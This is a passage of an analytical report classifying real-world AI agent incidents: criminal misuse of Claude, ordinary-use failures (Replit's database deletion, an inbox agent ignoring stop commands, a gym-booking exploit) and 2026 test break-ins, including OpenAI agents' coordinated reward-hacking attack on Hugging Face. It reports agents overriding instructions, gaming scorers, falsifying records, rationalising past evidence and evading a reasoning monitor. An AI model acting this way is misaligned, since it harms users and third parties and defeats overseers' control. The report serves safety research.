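GTG-1002 also closely matches the account of misuse that Narayanan and Kapoor published five months earlier, in which attackers combine harmless steps. Its operators gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. As Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected, Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop the operators at first.

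Their preference for defences outside the model also holds up fairly well. Clark found nothing new in JADEPUFFER's individual techniques, some of which relied on weaknesses that had been public for years. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. Fixing known weaknesses would therefore have prevented some of the harm. But the same report describes a Russian espionage group whose agents automatically reworked its malware when security software detected it. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, capable attackers could now adapt faster than defenders can respond. If that happened often in practice, tool-view proponents' confidence in ordinary defences would look misplaced.

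Some of the tool view's other safeguards don't work here because they depend on an operator who wants to prevent harm. An approval step can protect a clinic from harmful actions by its booking agent, but in the GTG-1002 case the people approving the AI's actions were the spies behind the attack.

### Whether skilled execution counts for the mind view

The argument for the mind view starts from how the agents worked. A simple script repeats whatever its author wrote, but JADEPUFFER's agent diagnosed a failed step and tried a different one. By adapting to obstacles, it showed a fair amount of what Yudkowsky and Soares call wanting. Anyone who calls the agent "just a tool" has to explain why it needed so little human direction.

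Someone who holds the tool view can reply that tools don't have to be passive. A satellite navigation system finds a new route when its driver misses a turning, and nobody thinks it wants to reach the destination. The agents adapted far more flexibly than that, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about whether people can control AI and whose choices lead to the harm, so flexibility alone doesn't refute it.

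A hired burglar is a harder comparison because he clearly has a mind. Suppose a collector pays him to steal a painting. He plans the route, copes with an unexpected alarm and chooses nearly every step, but the theft still began with the collector. The burglar may want only his fee. His skill shows that he can pursue a goal, but not whether any goal of his own would have led him to steal without the collector.

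The burglar's own aims would show if they differed from the collector's. He might also steal the silver for himself, or go back to the house after the collector had called off the job. An investigator can look for similar signs in an AI attack, such as an agent that diverts stolen money to an account its operator doesn't control or continues after the operator cancels the attack. None of the three accounts describes such behavior.

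Some of the agents' behaviour worked against their operators. Claude's invented findings wasted the spies' time, and the lost key left JADEPUFFER's operator with nothing to sell. Both look like errors, since investigators found no other aim that either served. If JADEPUFFER's operator wanted the data to be recoverable so that it could be traded for a ransom, the permanent loss was an accident during a crime. The attack as a whole is still misuse, because the victim lost data only as a result of the operator's attempt to extort money.

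In GTG-1002, Claude may have been more like a locksmith than a burglar. The operators told Claude that the work was defensive, much as a thief might tell a locksmith that he was locked out of his own house. The locksmith opens the door skilfully and may be careless not to ask for proof, but people would blame the thief for the burglary. A model can also refuse work. In a Russian propaganda operation that Anthropic describes, Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. Such a refusal could come from the model's training and does not require a goal that nobody gave it.

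Skilled execution is therefore evidence of what AI can do, but it is little evidence of where an AI's goals come from. It still matters to the mind view because an agent that can plan and adapt through a long attack is closer to the powerful systems that Omohundro and Bostrom described. If investigators with complete logs kept finding that such agents served only their operators, this would begin to count against the mind view's stronger predictions. The public accounts of these three cases are too incomplete to count as evidence of that kind.

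### Why the trend is still unknown

Later cases suggest attackers are giving agents more of the work. Anthropic describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In some, people used Claude as an engineering assistant, while in others groups of agents worked on several victims at once for hours or days. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran 13 unsupervised agents that gathered public material on a schedule.

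People still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. Attacks in which the AI acted more autonomously also did not reliably do more damage. Anthropic says that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

These cases cannot show how fast AI-run attacks are growing, or whether they are becoming a larger share of all attacks. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel examples it had found, and says they are not typical misuse. A series of reports that always features the newest methods will show steady escalation even if the ordinary attacker has changed little.

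A larger set of cases has some of the same problems. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, attacks are becoming more autonomous, but the most common use was producing malware and other offensive tools, which 67.3 per cent of the accounts did. Making a tool is preparation, and doesn't show who or what later used the tool.

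The 832 accounts are also only those one company caught. Its records would not include the attacker who used DeepSeek unless that person also used Claude. Some criminals run their attacks on AI accounts stolen from legitimate customers, so the activity looks like the customers' own. Failed attacks rarely reach the public record.

Better detection can also make attacks appear to increase, as it can with incidents in the databases. After GTG-1002, Anthropic began developing systems to spot autonomous attacks early, so it may report more of them even if the actual number stays the same.

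Outside assessments do not give the number of attacks either. In August 2026, the security company ZeroFox had not yet seen packaged kits for agent-run attacks on sale, and judged that the agents' output was unreliable and likely to produce ransom demands that didn't work. A month later, Anthropic reported that several attackers had used attack frameworks that anyone could download. Both observations can be true, since criminals have less reason to buy kits when they can get frameworks for free. To estimate a trend, researchers would need a sample of break-ins chosen without regard to whether AI was involved, and investigators would have to answer the same questions about control for each one, year after year.

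## Classifying agent failures in ordinary use

Agents also cause damage that nobody wanted while doing ordinary jobs for users or firms, with no criminal directing them and nobody testing them. These cases are not misuse, so the question is whether the agent made a mistake, broke a rule to get the job done, or pursued an aim that nobody gave it.

### AIR's figures on failures without an attacker

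Kumar and colleagues sort AIR's 487 records by how each event became known. They call an event a "safety failure" if no attacker triggered it.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Disclosure of a weakness by the people who found it | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

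Safety failures have the highest share of realised harm, but people seldom report harmless mistakes, so this share probably overstates how often a failing agent hurts somebody. Security researchers, by contrast, publish weaknesses so that someone will fix them before they do any harm.

Of the 92 safety failures, 38 involve the kind of agent that people now use for errands and office work, and 34 of those caused realised harm. Another 44 (a figure obtained by subtraction) involve physical machines, such as robots or vehicles, that do not run on generative AI. In the remaining 10, AIR lists something other than the agent's action as the main factor.

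Harm occurred in 54 per cent of AIR's cases involving fully autonomous systems, against 8 per cent of those involving assistants, but this difference largely reflects the mix of sources. It disappears among the 38 safety failures, where harm occurred in all 5 cases involving assistants or systems that ask for approval, 16 of the 17 involving semi-autonomous systems, and 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous ones. These groups are too small to show that autonomy is harmless.

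Standard security tests can miss failures of this kind. Kumar and colleagues found that every case in InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, depends on an attacker planting an instruction. An agent could pass them all and still delete its owner's files unprompted. The researchers' employer has a commercial interest in agent security, but this matters little here because the finding concerns InjecAgent's design and does not rely on AIR's labels.

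### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, treated the deletion as a problem of access. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and that this "should never be possible". Programmers normally test changes on a development database, separate from the production database that customers rely on. Replit began separating the two automatically. Fortune (2025) reported that it also improved its rollback system, which restores earlier versions, and worked on a "planning-only"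 mode that lets users discuss changes without risk to live code. The fixes suggest that the freeze had been only an instruction in a conversation that nothing in the software enforced.

Lemkin was more concerned about the agent's disobedience. He accepted that Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool", but asked how anyone could use it for live work if it "ignores all orders", according to The Stack.

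Both men could be right, because Masad was explaining how the agent was able to delete the data and Lemkin was describing what it did. Lemkin had repeated his instruction, so the agent had almost certainly received it. Breaking the freeze was overreach if the agent was still trying to build his application. The deletion is more like an accident, since an application is of little use without its data. Separate databases would have prevented the loss while still letting the agent write code.

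The agent's false statements need a separate explanation. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. According to Fortune, he thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known what was possible. The statement made the damage look worse than it was, so it would be an odd way to hide a mistake. The fake data and fake reports that Lemkin alleged are more worrying, since he said the agent used them to cover up bugs. But training that rewards work for looking good could explain them even if the agent had no hidden aim.

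### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent built with OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. In posts quoted in Willison (2026), she said this had worked well on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a shorter summary to make room for more. The agent lost her instruction to wait in the process.

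The agent then began to delete old emails in bulk. In a screenshot described on Willison's blog, Yue asks at 6.00 pm what it is doing, then tells it to stop at 6.01, 6.02 and 6.03. The agent kept running commands, one with a note about looping "until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on.

Lost instructions explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued while Yue was sending it messages to stop. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) says that the agent explicitly ignored her and later acknowledged breaking her instructions. But the screenshot does not show whether the model had received each message before it ran its next command. The agent was overreaching if it read the messages and kept deleting, but it was not disobeying them during that time if they were waiting in a queue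 until it finished a batch of work.

Compaction may not fully explain how the incident started either. OpenClaw keeps standing instructions in text files that users can edit, and Yue had already removed every line she could find that told the agent to be proactive. She said she might have missed something and had not worked that part out, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

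On this evidence, the first deletions were an accident, and the later ones should stay classified as "unclear". Ordinary safeguards would have helped, such as email access that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, or a stop button that worked from her phone. She had neither, which is surprising for someone who works on alignment, but she did take the sensible precaution of trying the agent on a small inbox first. That precaution failed because the fault only appeared with a large inbox.

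### The Meta agent that answered a colleague

A month later, one of Meta's own agents caused a security alert without touching the systems involved. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used the agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which had seen an incident report and internal messages. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view. Futurism reported that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

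Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled", according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). In a longer statement that Slashdot quotes from The Verge, Clayton said the employee knew from a footer that the answer came from a bot. Clayton also said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the exposure would have been avoided "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

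Clayton's argument fits the tool view closely and is mostly right about the harmful step, in which a person acted on the agent's bad advice. The exposure was an accident, because the engineer could have read the same answer in a private window, believed it and pasted it into the forum with the same result.

The statement is less fair about the agent and about Meta. Posting the answer was an action, and the engineer had not approved it. It was mild overreach if the agent could tell that the answer was meant only for the engineer, but the published accounts do not describe an explicit ban on posting. Meta also had an interest in presenting the incident as one employee's lapse. It built the agent and let it post, and its systems allowed one person's change to expose sensitive data for two hours. An approval step before posting might have prompted the engineer to check the advice. Even if nobody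 had checked it, a second check on changes to data access could have caught the error.

### The gym waiting list

In the best-known case of August 2026, an Australian man asked an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude to book him a gym class. Accounts of the case differ, but they trace back to one ABC News report of 10 August. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), issued advice about the case the next day, but it repeated ABC's account and did not say it had investigated.

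ABC identified the man only as Andrew. It published messages between him and the agent, so the account doesn't rest only on his memory. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* says that neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment. Nobody has identified the other customer. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Engadget remarked that some stories of this kind feel like marketing, because an agent that goes too far at least appears to be powerful. The outline is plausible, but nobody on the gym's side has confirmed it.

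The agent first reported that it could book Andrew into classes far earlier than the gym allowed. He then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class (The Indian Express, *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*). The agent found that the software did not check who was cancelling a place, and it removed the person at the top of the list. According to the agent's own message, that person lost their place in the queue and Andrew moved from fourth to third. Headlines often describe the agent instead as cancelling a stranger's booking and giving Andrew the place.

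Andrew asked the agent to reverse the change, and it replied that it couldn't. At his request, it then drafted an email warning the software's supplier about the flaw.

The AI-generated label in OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes the system as "used and misused". Misuse would require Andrew to have wanted the stranger removed, and his attempt to undo the removal suggests that he did not. But he already knew that the agent had found a way round the gym's limits, so he had some reason to be careful about what he asked next. ASD called the behaviour "specification gaming", its term for a shortcut that achieves the objective but conflicts with the user's intent.

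This is the clearest overreach of the four cases. To get Andrew what he wanted, the agent took a step that he had not allowed and that most people would know was wrong. Its message presented the removal as a test of whether the software would permit it. Later, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, it admitted that it should have tested the move before making it for real. The two explanations do not fit together well, which is a good reason to judge the agent by what it did.

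Engadget asked what Andrew could have done differently, since nobody thinks to forbid an assistant from hacking a gym. This is a fair objection to blaming the user's instructions. A simpler remedy was for the gym's software to check that each cancellation came from the person who held the place. ASD also recommended that people approve an agent's actions, particularly those that might affect others. Either measure would have left the agent able to book a class, so the tool view's prediction about safeguards holds here. But Bill Simpson-Young, who runs the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety organisation, told ABC that the internet runs on software full of security flaws and that capable agents can operate quickly and at scale. If he is right, a great many small businesses will need to make software repairs they could previously put off.

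Criminal law offers little help in deciding who was responsible. IBTimes UK points out that the relevant Australian offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had asked only for a place in a class.

### Counting user reports of scheming

Four well-known cases can't show how often agents behave like this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for a larger sample in the screenshots and chat links that people post on X. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned.

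Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or alarm. An inexpensive language model narrowed these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. A score of at least 5 meant that scheming-related behaviour seemed more likely than a mundane explanation. After removing duplicates and apparent experiments, they had 698 incidents.

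Of these, 516 (74 per cent) scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. One scored 8, and none scored 9. Most of the harm was small or easy to repair.

The monthly count rose from 65 at the start to 319 at the end, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so growing interest in the subject explains part of the increase but probably not all of it. Incidents per screened post still nearly tripled. But OpenClaw came out at the start of 2026 and brought personal agents to many more people, so there were far more opportunities for incidents in the final month. If the use of agents tripled, that could explain the rest of the increase without any change in how they behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that greater use or better reporting could account for some of the rise.

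Self-reported transcripts also have weaknesses that scoring cannot remove. A chat link is hard to fake, but a screenshot is easy to crop or forge, and it may leave out the instruction that would explain the behaviour. On a test set of 52 posts, two human reviewers agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.70 where 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was slightly higher, but the reviewers and Claude could judge only what the posts included.

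An agent's confession is even weaker evidence, because a sycophantic model may agree with an accusation whether or not it is true. In one reported incident, an agent recommended a design that would have kept it at the centre of a system, then admitted to a "control bias" when its user confronted it.

Some of the 698 incidents are plain errors, even as Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe them. Google's coding agent Antigravity misunderstood a request to clear a cache and wiped a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. The incidents are therefore best treated as leads to investigate. They do show that users often report agents breaking explicit rules, and that the news-based databases mostly miss these cases. In one incident, a coding agent recognised that it had permission only to read files, then gave itself permission to write one.

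### Looking for a goal that nobody gave

None of the four agents appears to have had a goal of its own. Replit's agent had nothing to gain from an empty database, and Meta's agent was answering the question it had been given. The gym agent had no use for a place in a class, and it helped to report the flaw it had exploited. Yue's agent comes closest to an exception because it continued after she told it to stop, but it was still clearing out her old email, which was the subject of her request.

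Company records of agents at work contain more deliberate rule-breaking than these four cases. METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It took 24 of them from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and believes most of those happened in real use. Of all 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception, and 5 involved deception that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. It adds that companies may have missed worse incidents or kept them private.

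The highest-scoring incident in the London study is a better candidate. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Its owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such a post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues interpret the post as an attempt to get the code accepted. On that reading it was overreach, because the agent was still pursuing the contribution it had set out to make. It might also have been imitating how some programmers behave online after a rejection.

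Another incident on their list would be stronger evidence if investigators could confirm it. An operator revoked an agent's access to Discord, a chat service, and the agent reportedly took over another agent's account and kept posting. If posting was still part of its job, the agent overreached after losing one of its tools. If the operator had also ended the job, the agent was pursuing something nobody wanted from it any longer, and the case would meet the test for a goal of its own. Investigators could tell which it was from the operator's instructions and the agent's logs, but the public evidence is a post on X.

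## Classifying break-ins by AI agents under test

Developers test how well a model can hack by telling it to break into practice targets. During such tests in 2026, agents from several companies broke into the systems of real organisations that were not involved in the tests. Nobody asked for these attacks, so they are not misuse. Some of the agents also wrote in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task. These cases are harder to explain under the tool view than any others in the record.

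### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each of which required an agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a secret string, the "flag". Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the test ran in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

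METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. While looking for ways to cheat, some of these agents noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all shared. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

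The agents soon worked out what their flags should be. As METR understands it, they could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI was not running. One agent acted as a manager and sent out hundreds of assignments.

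Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. Early the next day, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 eventually took part in the attack.

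OpenAI said the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to connected systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it was never used. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials in those agents' stored files, and the two companies realised they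 were probably investigating the same incident.

### When it began

Accounts of the attack give starting dates that range from April to July, because they describe the start of different things.

| Date in 2026 | What began |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents first wrote a file to the shared internal service |
| 12 May | An agent first left a message there asking others for help |
| 26 May | Agents first reached the internet through the service |
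| 26 June | Agents gained administrator control of the service |
| 8 July | Agents got online again and set up new message boards, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |

METR's investigation officially covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which accurately describes the main evidence. The two reports seem to disagree by seven hours about when the July message board started, because there were two boards. The agent that set up the more popular one did not know about the first.

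The choice of date affects how much blame falls on OpenAI. The incident was sudden if it began on 11 July, but if it began in May, OpenAI had several warnings and about two months to act. One of its teams saw agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Its report says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

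### What the agents were after

Early accounts said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report likewise says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

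METR came to a somewhat different conclusion, that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. It took 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and had an AI system label the reasons they gave in their written reasoning, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
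| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check the labels closely, and says the two motives were hard to separate. The accounts therefore differ in emphasis. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test by means that the people who set it had ruled out, which is reward hacking, the term OpenAI also uses.

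OpenAI explains why the agents went so far partly by the tasks and partly by training. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model has ever solved, yet those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that the model had received rewards for similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs, as did probing the surrounding computer systems. The July agents had also trained while the earlier message board existed.

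OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", not merely as the result of a configuration accident.

METR's findings also call for some caution. OpenAI set the scope, could remove non-public information from the text, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says it stands by its conclusions. A bigger problem is that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read. Agents running on the same model had joined the attack. METR also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, so the summaries may be too charitable.

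### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which its model Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the search found three incidents. The search missed a fourth, which dates from January 2026.

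In all four incidents, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to escape from anything. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target in four runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time, it recognised that the company was real but carried on, generally assuming that the company must be part of the exercise.

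Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. It needed an email address to open an account there, so it first tried to get a phone number, which led it to look for ways to get money. It eventually found a free email provider. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early on, it had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

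An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not studied that case as closely as the others.

In its July post, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, on the grounds that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of that defence, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

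The change came from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its transcript and altered the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it was more likely to do harm but attacked about as readily as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model pursued the task recklessly and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

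The same method made the internal research model look worse. It kept attacking in most of the restarted runs, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did better than its record suggests, because it became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that agents coordinated with each other, tried to evade oversight, or pursued a goal beyond the assigned task. It has agreed to let METR investigate all four. Until METR reports, these conclusions rest on Anthropic's reading of its own transcripts.

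### Applying the four questions

The first of the four questions is what people asked for, and in all these cases it was a flag from a practice target. The table shows the answers to the other three.

| Case | What people had forbidden | What the agents did at the limit | What would have prevented it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Any method but the specified one | Recognised the attack as out of scope and mostly continued | Halting the tests after the June alert; monitoring the agents' reasoning | Overreach |
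| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing explicit about outside systems | Explained away signs that the target was real | A closed connection | Overreach |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing explicit about outside systems | Recognised a real company and assumed it was fair game | A closed connection; a list of permitted targets | Overreach, but a weak case |
| Claude internal model | Nothing explicit about outside systems | Stopped once it accepted that the target was real | A closed connection | Accident |
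| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Nothing explicit about outside systems | Tried to abort, then broke in | A closed connection; a working way to abort | Unclear |

The Hugging Face case is the clearest overreach of the five because the agents had received the rule and discussed it at length. One wrote that its task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." The case against Mythos 5 depends on how sincere its stated belief that it was in a simulation was. If the belief was entirely sincere, the break-in was an accident, but Anthropic's experiments make full sincerity hard to accept. Nobody had told Opus 4.7 that the real company was off limits, so it had to infer this, as any person would have done.

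Meta and Google have also traced break-ins by their agents to misconfigured tests. Misconfiguration answers the fourth question, because it explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer. It doesn't explain what the agent did there, and the Claude models behaved quite differently from one another after the same kind of mistake.

An agent also accessed Australia's Medicare system, and OpenAI sent notices to more than 100 organisations. Neither fact is enough to classify a break-in without the agents' instructions and transcripts.

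### How often it happens

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but they are not directly comparable because the institute counted unsanctioned actions and Anthropic counted intrusions into real organisations.

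Anthropic's denominator is also doubtful. The company chose those 141,006 runs because it thought Claude could have reached the internet in them, but later found that it had left some out. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no further case as serious as the four. Dividing seven runs by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because in most of those transcripts Claude had no opportunity to break into anything.

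Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what share of all the agents in the test joined the Hugging Face attack, because the company has published only that there were tens of thousands of agents. METR reports that, of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. This shows how readily agents followed one another once they had found the board, but not how many would have gone looking for it.

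None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. Companies test hacking ability with safeguards switched off, because safeguards that block attacks would hide what the model can do. The commercial versions have filters for hacking, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and sometimes a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that its customers use, and found that the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says that the filters on a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies were testing their own products, and OpenAI calls some of its results preliminary.

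Ordinary users also seldom order an agent to attack something and then give it days to work on an impossible task. But they run agents far more often than laboratories run hacking tests. If one test run in 100 exceeded its permitted limits and safeguards cut that rate to one in 10,000, a million ordinary runs would still produce 100 cases. The gym booking described earlier shows that an agent can overreach without being told to hack.

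Safeguards may also fail to catch this behaviour. One of Anthropic's new monitors checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. When the company ran it on the old transcripts, it missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

### The tool view's explanation

A defender of the tool view can point to a specific human choice behind each of these break-ins. Anthropic and its partner left a connection open and did not check it. OpenAI told agents to solve unsolvable tasks and let some of them work for days. Its training had rewarded cheating. It then ran tens of thousands of persistent agents at once through a shared service in which each could see traces of the others.

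Several of these choices meet the conditions for counting a human cause in the tool view's favour. Leaving out the unsolvable tasks, or closing Anthropic's connection, would not have weakened the tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to judge, because the people who made it had just repaired the flaw they knew about. But others in the company had seen agents passing messages and getting online six weeks earlier.

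This explanation also accounts for why the agents acted as if they feared a scorer that was not there. They had learned to pursue high scores, and after reading about a strict scoring method, they acted as if it applied to them. The agents may have been clever and dishonest, but the testers chose the test they were given.

The events after OpenAI's repair are much harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that ordinary safeguards will prevent most repeats. OpenAI rebuilt its shared service on 6 July and closed the known routes out, but within two days agents were back on the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. A defender of the prediction can fairly say that OpenAI fixed one flaw when it should have changed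 the design. But OpenAI took three months from the first file to shut down all of the activity, even though it had skilled security staff and full access to the logs.

The Mythos 5 experiments pose the same problem. If misconfiguration fully explained the model's behavior, the model should have stopped when it had better evidence that the target was real. It stopped only when the evidence left no room for doubt.

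### The mind view's explanation

Someone who holds the mind view can point to the agents' conduct. The agents knew the rule and broke it. They divided the work, appointed managers and invented rules for shared equipment, including a way to sign messages so that no agent could impersonate another. They collected passwords and computing resources that might be useful later, much as Omohundro had predicted. When one route closed, they tried another, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by wanting. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking, and none that did.

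In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined, an agent had also falsified the record of what it did. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, but agents were developing the technique to make cheating look legitimate.

More than one company's agents have behaved this way. METR notes that agents from other developers have set up improvised message boards, and Anthropic mentions a separate incident that the UK institute reported from its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Ajeya Cotra, who described the "sycophant" in 2021, was one of METR's investigators. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

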